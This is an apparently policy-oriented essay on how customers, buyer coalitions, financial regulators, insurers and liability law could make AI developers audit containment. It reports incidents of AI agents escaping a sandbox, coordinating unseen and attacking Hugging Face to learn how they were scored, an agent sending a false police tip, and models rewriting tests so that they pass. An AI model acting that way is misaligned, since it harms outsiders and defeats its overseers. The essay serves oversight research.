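The letter had no clear effect. Banking Dive reported that software security executives welcomed it and that some also wanted suppliers to be legally liable. Later in 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance published security controls for online software that address similar complaints, but it may well have done so without the letter. JPMorganChase has not publicly named any supplier that it dropped over the letter. The letter set no deadline or pass mark, so a supplier could agree with all of it and change nothing. The bank may have got more in private negotiations,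 where it can be specific.

Customers also commented extensively after the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* collected the views of security specialists, one of whom called AI "unpredictable by design". Others pointed to ordinary failings such as vulnerable software and excessive permissions. These are opinions, and several came from companies that sell security products.

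Within days of the Hugging Face disclosure, Nvidia launched an alliance to build open-source tools for finding and fixing AI security flaws. PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026) reports that the alliance had more than 35 founding members, including Capital One. These facts don't fully support the headline, because Capital One was one of the few founders whose main business is banking, and it can belong to the alliance while buying as much from closed developers as before.

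### What buyers have done

Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins on 30 July, one month into a quarter in which its revenue rose by 47%. If customers were leaving over containment, they were too few to show in total revenue. This is fairly weak evidence, because big companies take months to change suppliers and revenue might have grown faster without the incidents. The slowdown in growth doesn't show that customers were punishing Anthropic either, because companies were already worried about the cost of AI before the disclosure. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies that found disappointing returns.

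Customers have had much more success with data retention. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept the prompts and answers of its most powerful models for 30 days on every platform. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, published by Anthropic, describes this as part of the company's safety work. Many enterprise customers previously had agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. An adviser who works closely with Anthropic told Forlini that the industry "totally rejected" the rule.

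OpenAI took the opportunity to remind enterprise customers on 19 August that they could use its models without any data retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a replacement for its data retention rule two weeks later. The new system was meant to eventually give customers the privacy of zero retention while keeping safeguards against misuse. An Anthropic executive said the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

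The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large firms doing sensitive work had started to demand new guarantees, or to reduce or end their use of the models. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) said more cautiously that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen could restrict or stop their use unless Anthropic and OpenAI gave guarantees about intellectual property. It is unclear how much spending moved. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that by 23 November, enterprise customers could keep their prompts and answers on their own servers.

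So customers got a frontier developer to announce a policy change in less than three months, even while its sales were growing exceptionally fast. The condition they set helps to explain why. Many large customers had the same complaint, which raised the share of revenue at stake. A close rival already offered what they wanted, which raised p, and Anthropic could satisfy them without delaying a model. The complaint was also about the customers' own secrets, so they had good reason to carry out their threat to stop buying.

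A demand for audited containment could meet some of these conditions. Meeting it would cost a developer relatively little, and if OpenAI or Google started advertising audit results, customers would have another supplier to switch to. So far, though, there is no large group of customers who care enough to switch.

Some companies have also refused to share specialist data, which Anthropic and OpenAI need to improve their models for particular industries. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that a major US financial services firm, a large US utility and an enterprise software company each turned down requests for data. The original report, The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data*, attributes the difficulty of getting data to distrust of the developers. According to PYMNTS, the companies that hold the data fear helping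 a future competitor.

A refusal to share data is more credible than a threat to stop buying, because a bank can withhold its fraud records and keep using the model. The condition would need an extra term for the value of the data, which could be large even for a customer that spends little. A bank with records of decades of lending decisions might therefore get audit rights in exchange for sharing some of those records, even if its subscription fees alone would not be enough. It would have to act fairly soon, because the developers are already looking for ways to acquire the same expertise without the bank's data.

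## Buyers acting together, and regulators acting through buyers

Fifty banks that make the same demand of a developer put more of its revenue at risk than one bank does, and they can split the cost of checking whether it complies.

Suppose an audit of the developer's containment costs $2 million and is worth $100,000 to each of the 50 banks. Together they would gain $5 million from it, so the audit is worth doing. But a bank that commissioned it alone would lose $1.9 million. If all 50 split the bill, each pays $40,000 and comes out $60,000 ahead, yet each would do better if the other 49 paid and passed on the results. If enough banks wait for somebody else to pay, nobody commissions the audit, which economists call the free-rider problem.

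A conditional pledge helps a little. The banks could agree that nobody pays unless at least 30 sign up, which limits each share to about $67,000, so no bank risks paying more than the audit is worth. However, a bank that expects 30 others to sign can still save money by staying out. The group could therefore share the report only with banks that join.

A group of banks that pays for an audit of an AI developer can restrict the report to its members. But if the audit leads the developer to fix its test environments, banks that paid nothing benefit too, and so do people who have never used AI. Publishing the findings would help outsiders check the developer's controls, but it would remove one of the main reasons to join the group.

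### One joint audit or several shared ones

Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty*, model two buyers and one supplier. The buyers choose how thoroughly to audit, and the supplier chooses how much effort to put into complying. The paper compares three arrangements:

- **Independent audits.** Each buyer audits separately and drops the supplier only if its own audit finds a violation.
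- **A joint audit.** The buyers split the cost of one audit, and both drop the supplier if it fails.
- **Shared audits.** Each buyer audits separately but shows the other its report, and both drop the supplier if it fails either audit.

The chance that the supplier complies, x, is

x = k/(1 + k) with independent audits

x = 2k/(1 + 2k) with a joint audit

where k = r(d − m)/α. Here d is the damage to a buyer if the public discovers a violation that its audit missed, m is the buyer's profit on the product, and α measures how expensive auditing is. The supplier's return on complying, r, goes up with what it would lose by being dropped and down with the cost of compliance. If k is 1, a joint audit raises the chance of compliance from 50% to 67%. If k is 4, it goes from 80% to 89%.

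In this model, the improvement comes from the buyers splitting the cost of the audit, which makes them willing to pay for a more thorough one. The threat of losing both customers at once does not add to it, because one audit that puts two contracts at risk gives the supplier no stronger an incentive than two equally thorough audits that each put one at risk. That threat would matter more to a real supplier that could survive the loss of one customer but not of both.

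Shared audits can make matters worse. This happens when

α < (d − m)(0.81 − r)

that is, when auditing is cheap and the supplier gains little from complying. Each buyer then leaves more of the auditing to the other. With one set of values from the paper's examples, and α set to 5, each buyer's chance of catching a violation falls from 73% to 47% once they share reports. The supplier's compliance slips from 93% to 91%. The loss is small, but it is a poor return on cooperation. Audits of AI developers are expensive, so this particular trap is less likely for them, and a joint audit would in any case use fewer of the scarce auditors.

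The term d − m, the buyer's loss from a violation minus its earnings from the product, is more worrying for AI. Caro and colleagues assume that it is positive. But if a developer's unreleased AI model harmed strangers and nobody blamed the developer's customers, d would be close to zero, and the buyers in their analysis would have no reason to audit, even if they could share the cost.

### The Bangladesh Accord

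Clothing brands have tried pooling their buying power on a large scale. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers had ordered the workers back in. Auditors had visited some of the factories inside but had not examined the building's structure.

Within weeks brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with two global union federations. About 220 eventually signed, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*. Its main terms were:

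- The brands paid for the programme according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.
- Independent engineers inspected each factory's structure, wiring and fire safety. The Accord published their findings and a repair plan.
- Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the governing committee, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.
- If a factory refused to make repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from it.
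- Unions could take a brand that broke its promises to binding arbitration.

The last of these terms dealt with the free-rider problem, because it let the unions enforce the contract against the buyers. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands for failing to make their suppliers repair factories on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly towards repairs.

In more than 1,600 factories, inspectors found tens of thousands of hazards, such as cracked columns, exposed wiring and exits that workers could not open. Early on, they advised the government to evacuate about a dozen buildings temporarily. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, reports that brands and owners were responsible for workers' pay during those closures. Hepburn (2017) found from the Accord's own data that factories had made significant progress on electrical and fire hazards by early 2017.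 Structural repairs took longer. When the first contract ended in 2018, factories had fixed roughly 85% of the problems found in the initial inspections.

Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, credits the design of the contract, which was legally binding, gave workers' representatives real power and obliged brands to stop buying from unsafe suppliers. This explanation is plausible because the voluntary audits before 2013 had none of those features and had missed much of what the engineers found.

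The Accord's effect on workers is harder to measure. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) uses six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey to compare garment workers with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other workers chosen to resemble them before the collapse. Working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations, according to a summary on VoxEU. Women's wages rose at first but later fell to an estimated 20% below what they would otherwise have been. These figures reflect everything that followed the disaster, including a higher minimum wage and retailers' reluctance to use small subcontractors, so the changes may not be due entirely to the Accord.

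A randomised trial gives cleaner evidence on a narrower question. North American brands such as Walmart and Gap had formed a separate scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, with weaker obligations. Boudreau (2021) randomly chose which of its factories would be monitored intensively for six months to enforce a law on safety committees, which factory owners had fiercely opposed. The monitored factories complied more, and some indicators of safety improved slightly, without a measurable loss of productivity. Most of the improvement came from factories already better managed. Buyers can therefore make suppliers comply more with a law they dislike, although this may not make the workplace much safer.

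The main criticism of the Accord is that the factories paid for much of the safety work. The brands had promised to ensure that enough money was available for repairs, but none of the managers interviewed for an article on LSE's blog had received a loan or any other help. A five-year research project summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre found that factories had to absorb the cost without raising their prices. The researchers doubted that the improvements would last without continuing incentives.

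The model predicts this, since the supplier earns least under a joint audit. Caro and colleagues suggest that the buyers pay some of their savings back to the supplier. The savings are large enough for this if the damage a violation would do to each buyer is greater than the supplier's cost of full compliance.

An AI version of the Accord would be harder to arrange in most ways, although a frontier developer can afford better containment much more easily than a Dhaka factory can afford a new staircase. A brand that dropped one factory could choose among thousands, whereas customers that dropped one leading developer would all need capacity from the same two or three rivals. Brands also joined after photographers had found their labels in the rubble, and no group of AI customers has yet faced similar blame. Even in clothing, the model remains unusual. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment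 in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* notes that no alternative to ordinary private audits, including enforceable agreements among brands, has spread widely.

More banks might sign a milder contract. They could copy the carmakers' freeze on new business by binding themselves not to adopt the *next* model from any developer that refused a joint audit.

### Nine hundred public agencies

The largest group of AI buyers so far is the GovAI Coalition. It began when the city of San José asked vendors about privacy and data use and found them reluctant to answer. Staff elsewhere had the same problem, and about 50 agencies came to the first meeting in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Counts differ, but ArcaMax reports more than 3,000 members from at least 900 agencies, including some in Canada, the United Kingdom and Spain.

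The coalition gives its members three things that a small city would struggle to produce by itself. The first is the FactSheet, the vendor questionnaire that mostly drew thin answers about training data and performance. The second is standard contract language, which gives agencies "more teeth" on AI-specific matters, according to slides from the GovAI Coalition. The third is the register of completed FactSheets, where agencies can also say whether they have used a product.

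Kuehnert and colleagues count more than 50 vendors taking part in the coalition's activities, and completing a FactSheet is now a condition of joining. But the coalition mostly checks whether a sheet is complete and leaves each agency to judge the quality of the answers, so a vendor can pass the coalition's review with uninformative answers.

The coalition also has no equivalent of the Accord's promise to stop buying. Members can use the contract language or leave it out, and no city has to reject a vendor that another member found evasive. Sharing the work of writing questions saves each member money, but a vendor that answers badly doesn't risk losing all of them as customers at once.

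The coalition could get more information by asking developers directly, since many vendors can't describe the models they build on. Some vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they wanted standard entries for the common models because "everyone is using GPT". The coalition could send one questionnaire to each of the few developers whose models underlie most of the products, and attach the replies to every vendor's FactSheet. If a developer refused, the coalition could note the refusal in the register next to each product that used that developer's model.

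Agencies also buy together, which is probably the more promising route. The GovAI Coalition says its members had submitted over 100 cooperative purchasing contracts by August 2025. Under these contracts, one agency negotiates and others can buy on the same terms. A county with a good lawyer could negotiate an audit right, and small towns using the contract would get it without bargaining.

### Banks that audit together

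Financial companies already jointly audit technology suppliers. In 2017 Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, started the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which now includes dozens of European banks and insurers. Its members send a combined team to inspect a cloud provider and share the findings. They have audited Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

This is NUPIC's method applied to software. The cloud providers have reason to like it, because they would rather deal with one audit team than with forty. Each bank still decides for itself what to do about the findings. The group could naturally extend its work from the data centre to the models that run in it, but there is no public record of a comparable joint audit of Anthropic or OpenAI.

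Security staff at banks also share questions for vendors. In 2024 FS-ISAC, a group whose member financial companies share information about cyber threats, published a guide for assessing vendors of generative AI. A small bank can use it to ask the questions a large bank would ask. Like the FactSheet, the guide doesn't commit anyone to reject a vendor that answers poorly.

### What competition law allows

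Banks compete with each other, so the law limits what they can agree on. An agreement among competitors not to deal with a particular company is a group boycott, which can be illegal even if the participants have good motives.

A 1961 American case closely resembles supplier qualification and suggests a legal risk for buyers who act together. Radiant Burners, which made gas heaters, claimed that a trade association had refused its product a seal of approval after tests that were not objective, and that gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for the heater. The Supreme Court ruled that, if these claims were true, the arrangement broke the law. Since a 1985 decision, courts have been less likely to condemn such agreements automatically. They usually consider whether the group has market power or controls something that competitors need, and whether it has a good reason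 for its rules.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are fairly permissive toward joint sustainability standards, and they define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights. Such a standard is unlikely to raise competition concerns if, among other things, the process is open, nobody has to join, members can set stricter rules for themselves, and members exchange no more sensitive information than necessary. It must also either leave prices much the same or cover no more than 20% of the market. It is unclear whether a standard for containing AI models would qualify.

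The following is a rough guide to what a group of banks could do, not a legal opinion:

| Joint action | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|
| Write a common questionnaire or audit standard | Low, if the criteria are objective and open to every developer |
| Pay for one audit and share the findings | Low to moderate, with limits on confidential information |
| Publish which developers passed | Moderate, since a developer may challenge the tests |
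| Agree that everyone will drop a developer that fails | High, especially if the banks together buy a large share of its output |
| Exchange prices or plans for what each bank will buy | High |

AI customers would therefore find the strongest part of the Accord the riskiest to copy. A sensible compromise is for banks to share the audit but decide individually how to act on the results, as Nadcap's members do.

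Even a weak legal threat can break up a group. In 2023 many large insurers left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, a climate group, after American state attorneys general suggested that it might violate antitrust law, though no court had ruled against it. A bank's lawyers would remember this episode if someone proposed an alliance on AI safety.

### American banks and their suppliers

A regulator can avoid both difficulties by requiring every bank to ask. No bank can then leave the work to the others, and the banks don't need to agree on anything among themselves.

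American regulators do a mild version of this. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance on banks' relationships with outside companies. It covers planning, checks before signing, the contract, monitoring and termination, much as a car company's supplier manual does. Under the guidance, banks should negotiate audit rights and notice of incidents where the risk justifies them. They may also work together on the checks.

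The agencies recognised that some suppliers won't negotiate. They advised a bank in that position to understand what it is giving up, and to consider whether the contract is still acceptable or another supplier would do. This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't forbid the purchase, so a developer can refuse an audit and still hope to keep the customer.

In earlier guidance, from 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC dealt specifically with models. They had credit scores and trading models in mind, but several of their expectations suit AI well. The guidance expects someone independent of a model's builders to test it and to have enough authority to challenge them. For a bought model, the bank should get evidence from the vendor about how it was designed and tested. If the vendor won't reveal the code, the bank should rely more on its own tests and on comparisons with other models. It should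 also have a plan in case it loses access to the model.

Banks object that this leaves them answering for systems they cannot inspect. When the US Treasury consulted on AI in 2024, financial companies said they struggled to get enough information from vendors to do the checks regulators expected. In a report that March, the Treasury had raised the idea of a "nutrition label" for AI systems, which would show buyers what data went into a model and where it came from.

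The complaint is partly fair. A bank can decide whether to use a model for lending decisions, and its regulator can reasonably hold it responsible for that choice. But the bank can't tell from testing the model whether the developer has a containment problem, and punishing the bank for not knowing would do little good.

Federal bank regulators might be able to examine AI developers' services directly. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, as if the banks performed them in-house, and they already examine large providers of banking software. It is uncertain whether the law would cover a developer that sells the same model to banks, law firms and schools. Even if it did, an examination would cover only the service that the bank uses.

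### The EU's rules for banks

The European Union goes further. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial companies. It makes them put certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. When a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include:

- measurable service levels, and notice of anything that could seriously affect them
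- help from the supplier during an incident
- a right for the bank, someone it appoints and its regulator to inspect and audit the supplier
- participation in the bank's security tests
- an exit plan, with a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

Banks may use joint audits and outside certificates, but for important functions they should not rely on certificates alone indefinitely. Rules from 2025 also require them to ensure that key subcontractors grant the same audit rights. An insurer that buys a claims assistant from a software vendor may therefore be able to demand access to the developer two contracts away, provided the assistant supports an important function. The vendor can tell the developer that the law requires the request, which is much more persuasive than citing a clause the insurer wrote itself.

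DORA also lets European regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the regulators start from registers in which financial companies list their technology contracts. The regulators then consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for important functions and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 the regulators designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

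Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list, but officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that, according to Marc Andries, the scheme's joint oversight director, AI companies had expressed interest in joining. He gave no timetable. A developer might welcome designation because it would reassure customers, or because a single supervisor could satisfy some of the demands the developer now gets from hundreds of banks.

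The supervisor can request information, investigate, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier that obstructs it can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum would be about $1.4 million a day and $250 million in total.

There is no such fine for rejecting a recommendation. The supplier has to explain its refusal, and the supervisor can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or stop using the service. In terms of the condition for a credible threat, this raises the chance that European financial customers leave, p, from a bluff to almost 1. Suppose they provide 3% of the developer's revenue. At a margin of 0.5, an order to leave would cost it

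0.03 × 1 × 0.5 × $50 billion = $750 million a year

If each of the same customers had only a 5% chance of leaving on its own, the expected loss would be $37.5 million. The regulator's power here comes entirely from its control over the buyers. But it would be reluctant to use that power, because a sudden order could disrupt the banks it is trying to protect.

Distance may also weaken the supervision. The 2025 list includes some European subsidiaries of American companies, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators would have over the cloud providers. A developer's Irish office may hold its European contracts while its researchers and test environments are in San Francisco.

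Britain has a similar scheme. The Treasury designated four cloud providers in July 2026, then added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three smaller companies in November. Oversight covers only the services that the financial system depends on (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). If Britain applied this limit to Anthropic, the supervisor could examine the service that answers a bank's requests but would have no clear right to examine an experiment on an unreleased model.

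Financial regulators could still ask about a developer's safety controls, because those controls affect whether its service stays available, which is squarely within DORA's purpose. When Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026 over the US government's worries about its safeguards, any bank that relied on it had an outage. A supervisor could reasonably ask how likely another withdrawal is, and the answer would depend partly on how the developer tests and contains its models.

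Other countries may follow. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, published tools for managing outside suppliers in 2023, and in October 2025 it drew attention to banks' growing dependence on a few AI companies. The board can't compel anyone, but national regulators often turn its recommendations into rules. Common rules would help because a developer could meet one set of audit terms more cheaply than twenty slightly different ones.

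### What insurers ask for

Insurers can also make a company check its suppliers, as they have done before with machinery. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, sold insurance against boiler explosions that included visits from its own engineers. Owners who ignored the engineers risked losing their policies, and safer boilers also protected the neighbors.

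Many insurers have so far preferred to limit their coverage of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In late 2025 several insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. A customer with such an exclusion bears more of the loss itself, so it has more reason to question the AI's developer, but it loses the help of an insurer that might have had the staff to do so.

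Other insurers sell cover that depends on an assessment. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, after its specialists examine them. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began offering cover that can pay out when a model performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. The AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents also links insurance to assessment. These policies give sellers a reason to test their products and keep testing them.

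However, they mostly concern the product in use. To influence a developer's internal experiments, an insurer would have to cover harm that an unreleased model does to outsiders, and make the policy conditional on audited containment. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is $50 million a year, which would justify a great deal of auditing. But if the policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer's expected loss is only $500,000 a year, so it would have no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the accident.

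## When the customer's interest is not safety

An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has no financial reason to worry about the rest of a $50 billion accident. Customers similarly have little financial reason to worry about any harm that falls on other people.

Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an accident by Δp. The accident would do harm h to the developer's customers and harm H to everyone else. The most that the customers would pay for the safeguard is

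Δp·h

while its value to society as a whole is

Δp·(h + H)

Suppose a second containment team would cost $5 million a year and cut the yearly risk of an accident from 2% to 1%. If the accident would cost customers $100 million and everyone else $10 billion, the team is worth $1 million a year to customers and $101 million a year in all. Society would gain far more than the team costs, but customers who considered only their own finances would be right to turn it down.

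Joint audits don't close this gap, because the $1 million is already the most that all the customers together would pay. The other $100 million of benefit goes to people who buy nothing from the developer.

Tomei and colleagues leave the same $100 million out of the expected return, E(X), in their formula for risk-adjusted value. They note that the formula can also miss fines and legal liabilities. A simple extension, which isn't in their paper, would subtract the part of the outside harm that the buyer has to pay for:

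RAV = E(X) − φ·p·H − λ·σ(X)

Suppose a bank is choosing between two equally good models. One developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that costs $10 billion. The other has a 1% chance and charges $1 million a year more. Let φ be the share of the accident's cost that the bank would bear. If φ is zero, the bank buys the cheaper model. It pays for the safer one only if φ × 0.01 × $10 billion is more than $1 million, which means φ must exceed 1%.

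So even a small share of the bill could change the bank's choice. But customers today would pay almost none of the bill for an accident with an unreleased model, and nobody can estimate the two risks nearly this precisely.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models in a sandbox, a sealed environment that was supposed to be offline. The models escaped to the internet and used a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that no OpenAI employee had directed them to do this and that nobody there knew about it for several days. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying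 mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

The models that did the damage weren't on sale, so no check on a purchased product would have covered them. A bank could have run five million clean trials on OpenAI's public models that summer and learned nothing about this experiment.

An audit of OpenAI's processes would have had a better chance, depending on what the auditor did:

- **Reading the configuration** might not have been enough. A sandbox can look offline on paper and still have a way out. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, the test environment was simply connected to the internet.
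- **Attacking the sandbox** would have been more useful, preferably with models as capable as the ones under test. A human tester with a week to spare may miss a route that hundreds of agents find.
- **Testing the alarms** looks the most promising. An auditor could have placed a harmless agent outside the sandbox and timed how long OpenAI took to notice it. If the answer was several days, that would have been a major finding, whatever route a real escape later took.

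The auditor could not have warned Hugging Face about a flaw that nobody knew existed. An AAL-1 audit covers only particular systems and might not have included this test environment. OpenAI would also have had to act on the findings before July. So a good audit would probably have been more likely to shorten the attack than to prevent it, though that would still have helped Hugging Face a lot.

OpenAI or its customers would have paid for the audit, though, and Hugging Face would have got much of the benefit. There is little sign that customers took their business elsewhere after the break-in.

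### Everyday failures and disasters

A sceptic would expect customers to press developers only about everyday failures such as invented figures, leaked files and rude replies, since these cost them money. A developer with such customers will spend its safety budget where those customers can see the results. It could even make matters worse by training a model until the complaints stop, without removing the cause of its misbehaviour.

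The usual reply is that everyday failures and disasters often share causes. Programmers get annoyed when they ask a model to fix code and it rewrites the test so that the broken code passes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did so to find out how their test was scored. In both cases, a model tries to get a good result by some means other than doing the task. Anthropic's experiment with 80 training environments also suggests a shared cause, since a model rewarded for cheating in them became more likely to break out of simulated test environments.

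Even a partial overlap between customers' concerns and the risk to outsiders would help. Suppose no customer has outsiders in mind, but 40% of the 2% yearly risk comes from causes that also bother customers. If their complaints lead the developer to halve that part, the total risk falls to 1.6%. With H at $10 billion, this saves outsiders an expected $40 million a year.

The reply is fairly convincing for faults in the model itself, if the developer fixes the cause rather than just hiding the symptom. It is much weaker for faults in the developer's own test environments, which customers never see.

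### Sending the developer the bill

Liability law could make the developer pay for some of the harm to outsiders. Under the ordinary negligence rule, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they only have to show that the developer caused the harm. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares strict liability with owning a tiger. In many places, the owner is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, even if the owner wasn't careless.

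Kahn writes that the idea gained support in October 2026, after Anthropic revealed that an internal agent had sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and tried to fill in US visa applications. The White House responded by ordering frontier developers to disclose any known incidents of this kind immediately and to help the organisations affected. According to Kahn, this was the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on the developers.

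With complete strict liability, the safeguard in the earlier example would be worth the full $101 million a year to the developer. Two things reduce this in practice. A company can't pay more than it has, and victims can't claim unless someone traces the harm to its source. If A is the most the developer could pay and q is the chance that victims trace the harm to it, the safeguard is worth roughly

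Δp·q·min(h + H, A)

For a smaller developer that could pay at most $4 billion, with q at 50%, that comes to $20 million a year, a fifth of the safeguard's value to society but 20 times what the customers would pay.

The chance of tracing the harm matters a great deal for internal deployment, because victims such as Services Australia may only find out what happened from the developer. Strict liability therefore needs to come with a duty to search and report. Without that duty, developers would have a reason to stop searching their old records.

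Nuclear law partly addresses the problem of a company that can't pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American plant operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident at any plant, contribute to a common pool. Together, these provide roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial stake in how carefully the others run their plants. But the law also caps the industry's liability at about that amount, which critics see as a subsidy.

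Kahn lists three drawbacks of strict liability for AI:

- It might not work. The limits on payment and proof are reasons to take this seriously, particularly for the worst accidents.
- It could curtail open-source development. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor or recall the copies, so it would be taking on a risk it can't control.
- It might push AI companies into their customers' markets. If a developer has to pay for what an insurer does with its model, it may prefer to handle the claims itself and keep the profit as well.

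A move from negligence to strict liability would also change why developers buy audits. Under negligence, a good report helps a developer show that it took care. Under strict liability the report is no defence, so an audit is worth buying only if it prevents accidents. Developers might buy fewer audits, but they would have less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

Courts may soon have to apply existing law to the Hugging Face attack. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Under strict liability, a plaintiff wouldn't need to prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

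Lawmakers could instead make customers liable, which would give them a direct reason to question their suppliers. This is reasonable for harm that a customer does with a model. An insurer whose AI claims agent damages another company's computers chose to use the agent and could have limited its access. Customer liability is much harder to justify for harm from a developer's private experiments, which the insurer knew nothing about and couldn't stop. Liability caps like those in developers' standard terms would also prevent the insurer from recovering much of the money from the developer.

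### The Pentagon's terms

Some customers want fewer safeguards. In 2026, enterprise customers objected to Anthropic's data retention rule, which was a safety measure, and got the company to replace it. The Pentagon was more direct that year, demanding that Anthropic remove its limits on what the Pentagon could do with the model.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that these limits existed only in the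 contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model.

Anthropic had done well by the usual standards of supplier qualification. It had received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it held a cloud security authorisation at the highest level for unclassified information. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

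The relationship then broke down over about six months:

- **Autumn 2025.** The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.
- **9 January 2026.** Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI.
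- **24 February.** Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the government.
- **26 February.** Amodei publicly refused.
- **27 February.** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
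- **3 March.** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

Amodei had given a different reason for each prohibition. He did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He worried that AI enabled surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

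Car companies usually try several milder measures before they remove a supplier, but the Pentagon went from an ultimatum to removal in about a week. One of the laws it used requires the secretary to conclude in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, but the court found nothing in the record about which ones the Pentagon had considered.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the four-page risk assessment, worried that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors and that Anthropic might alter the model's behaviour during an operation. An independent audit would have been an obvious response. An auditor with access to Anthropic's training and release process could have looked for evidence of these problems, although nobody can yet rule out every hidden behaviour in a model.

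### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) stresses that they are separate sources of authority. The results so far point in opposite directions:

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
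| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the measures for the time being | 8 April: court declines to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Position in November | Ruling in effect | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

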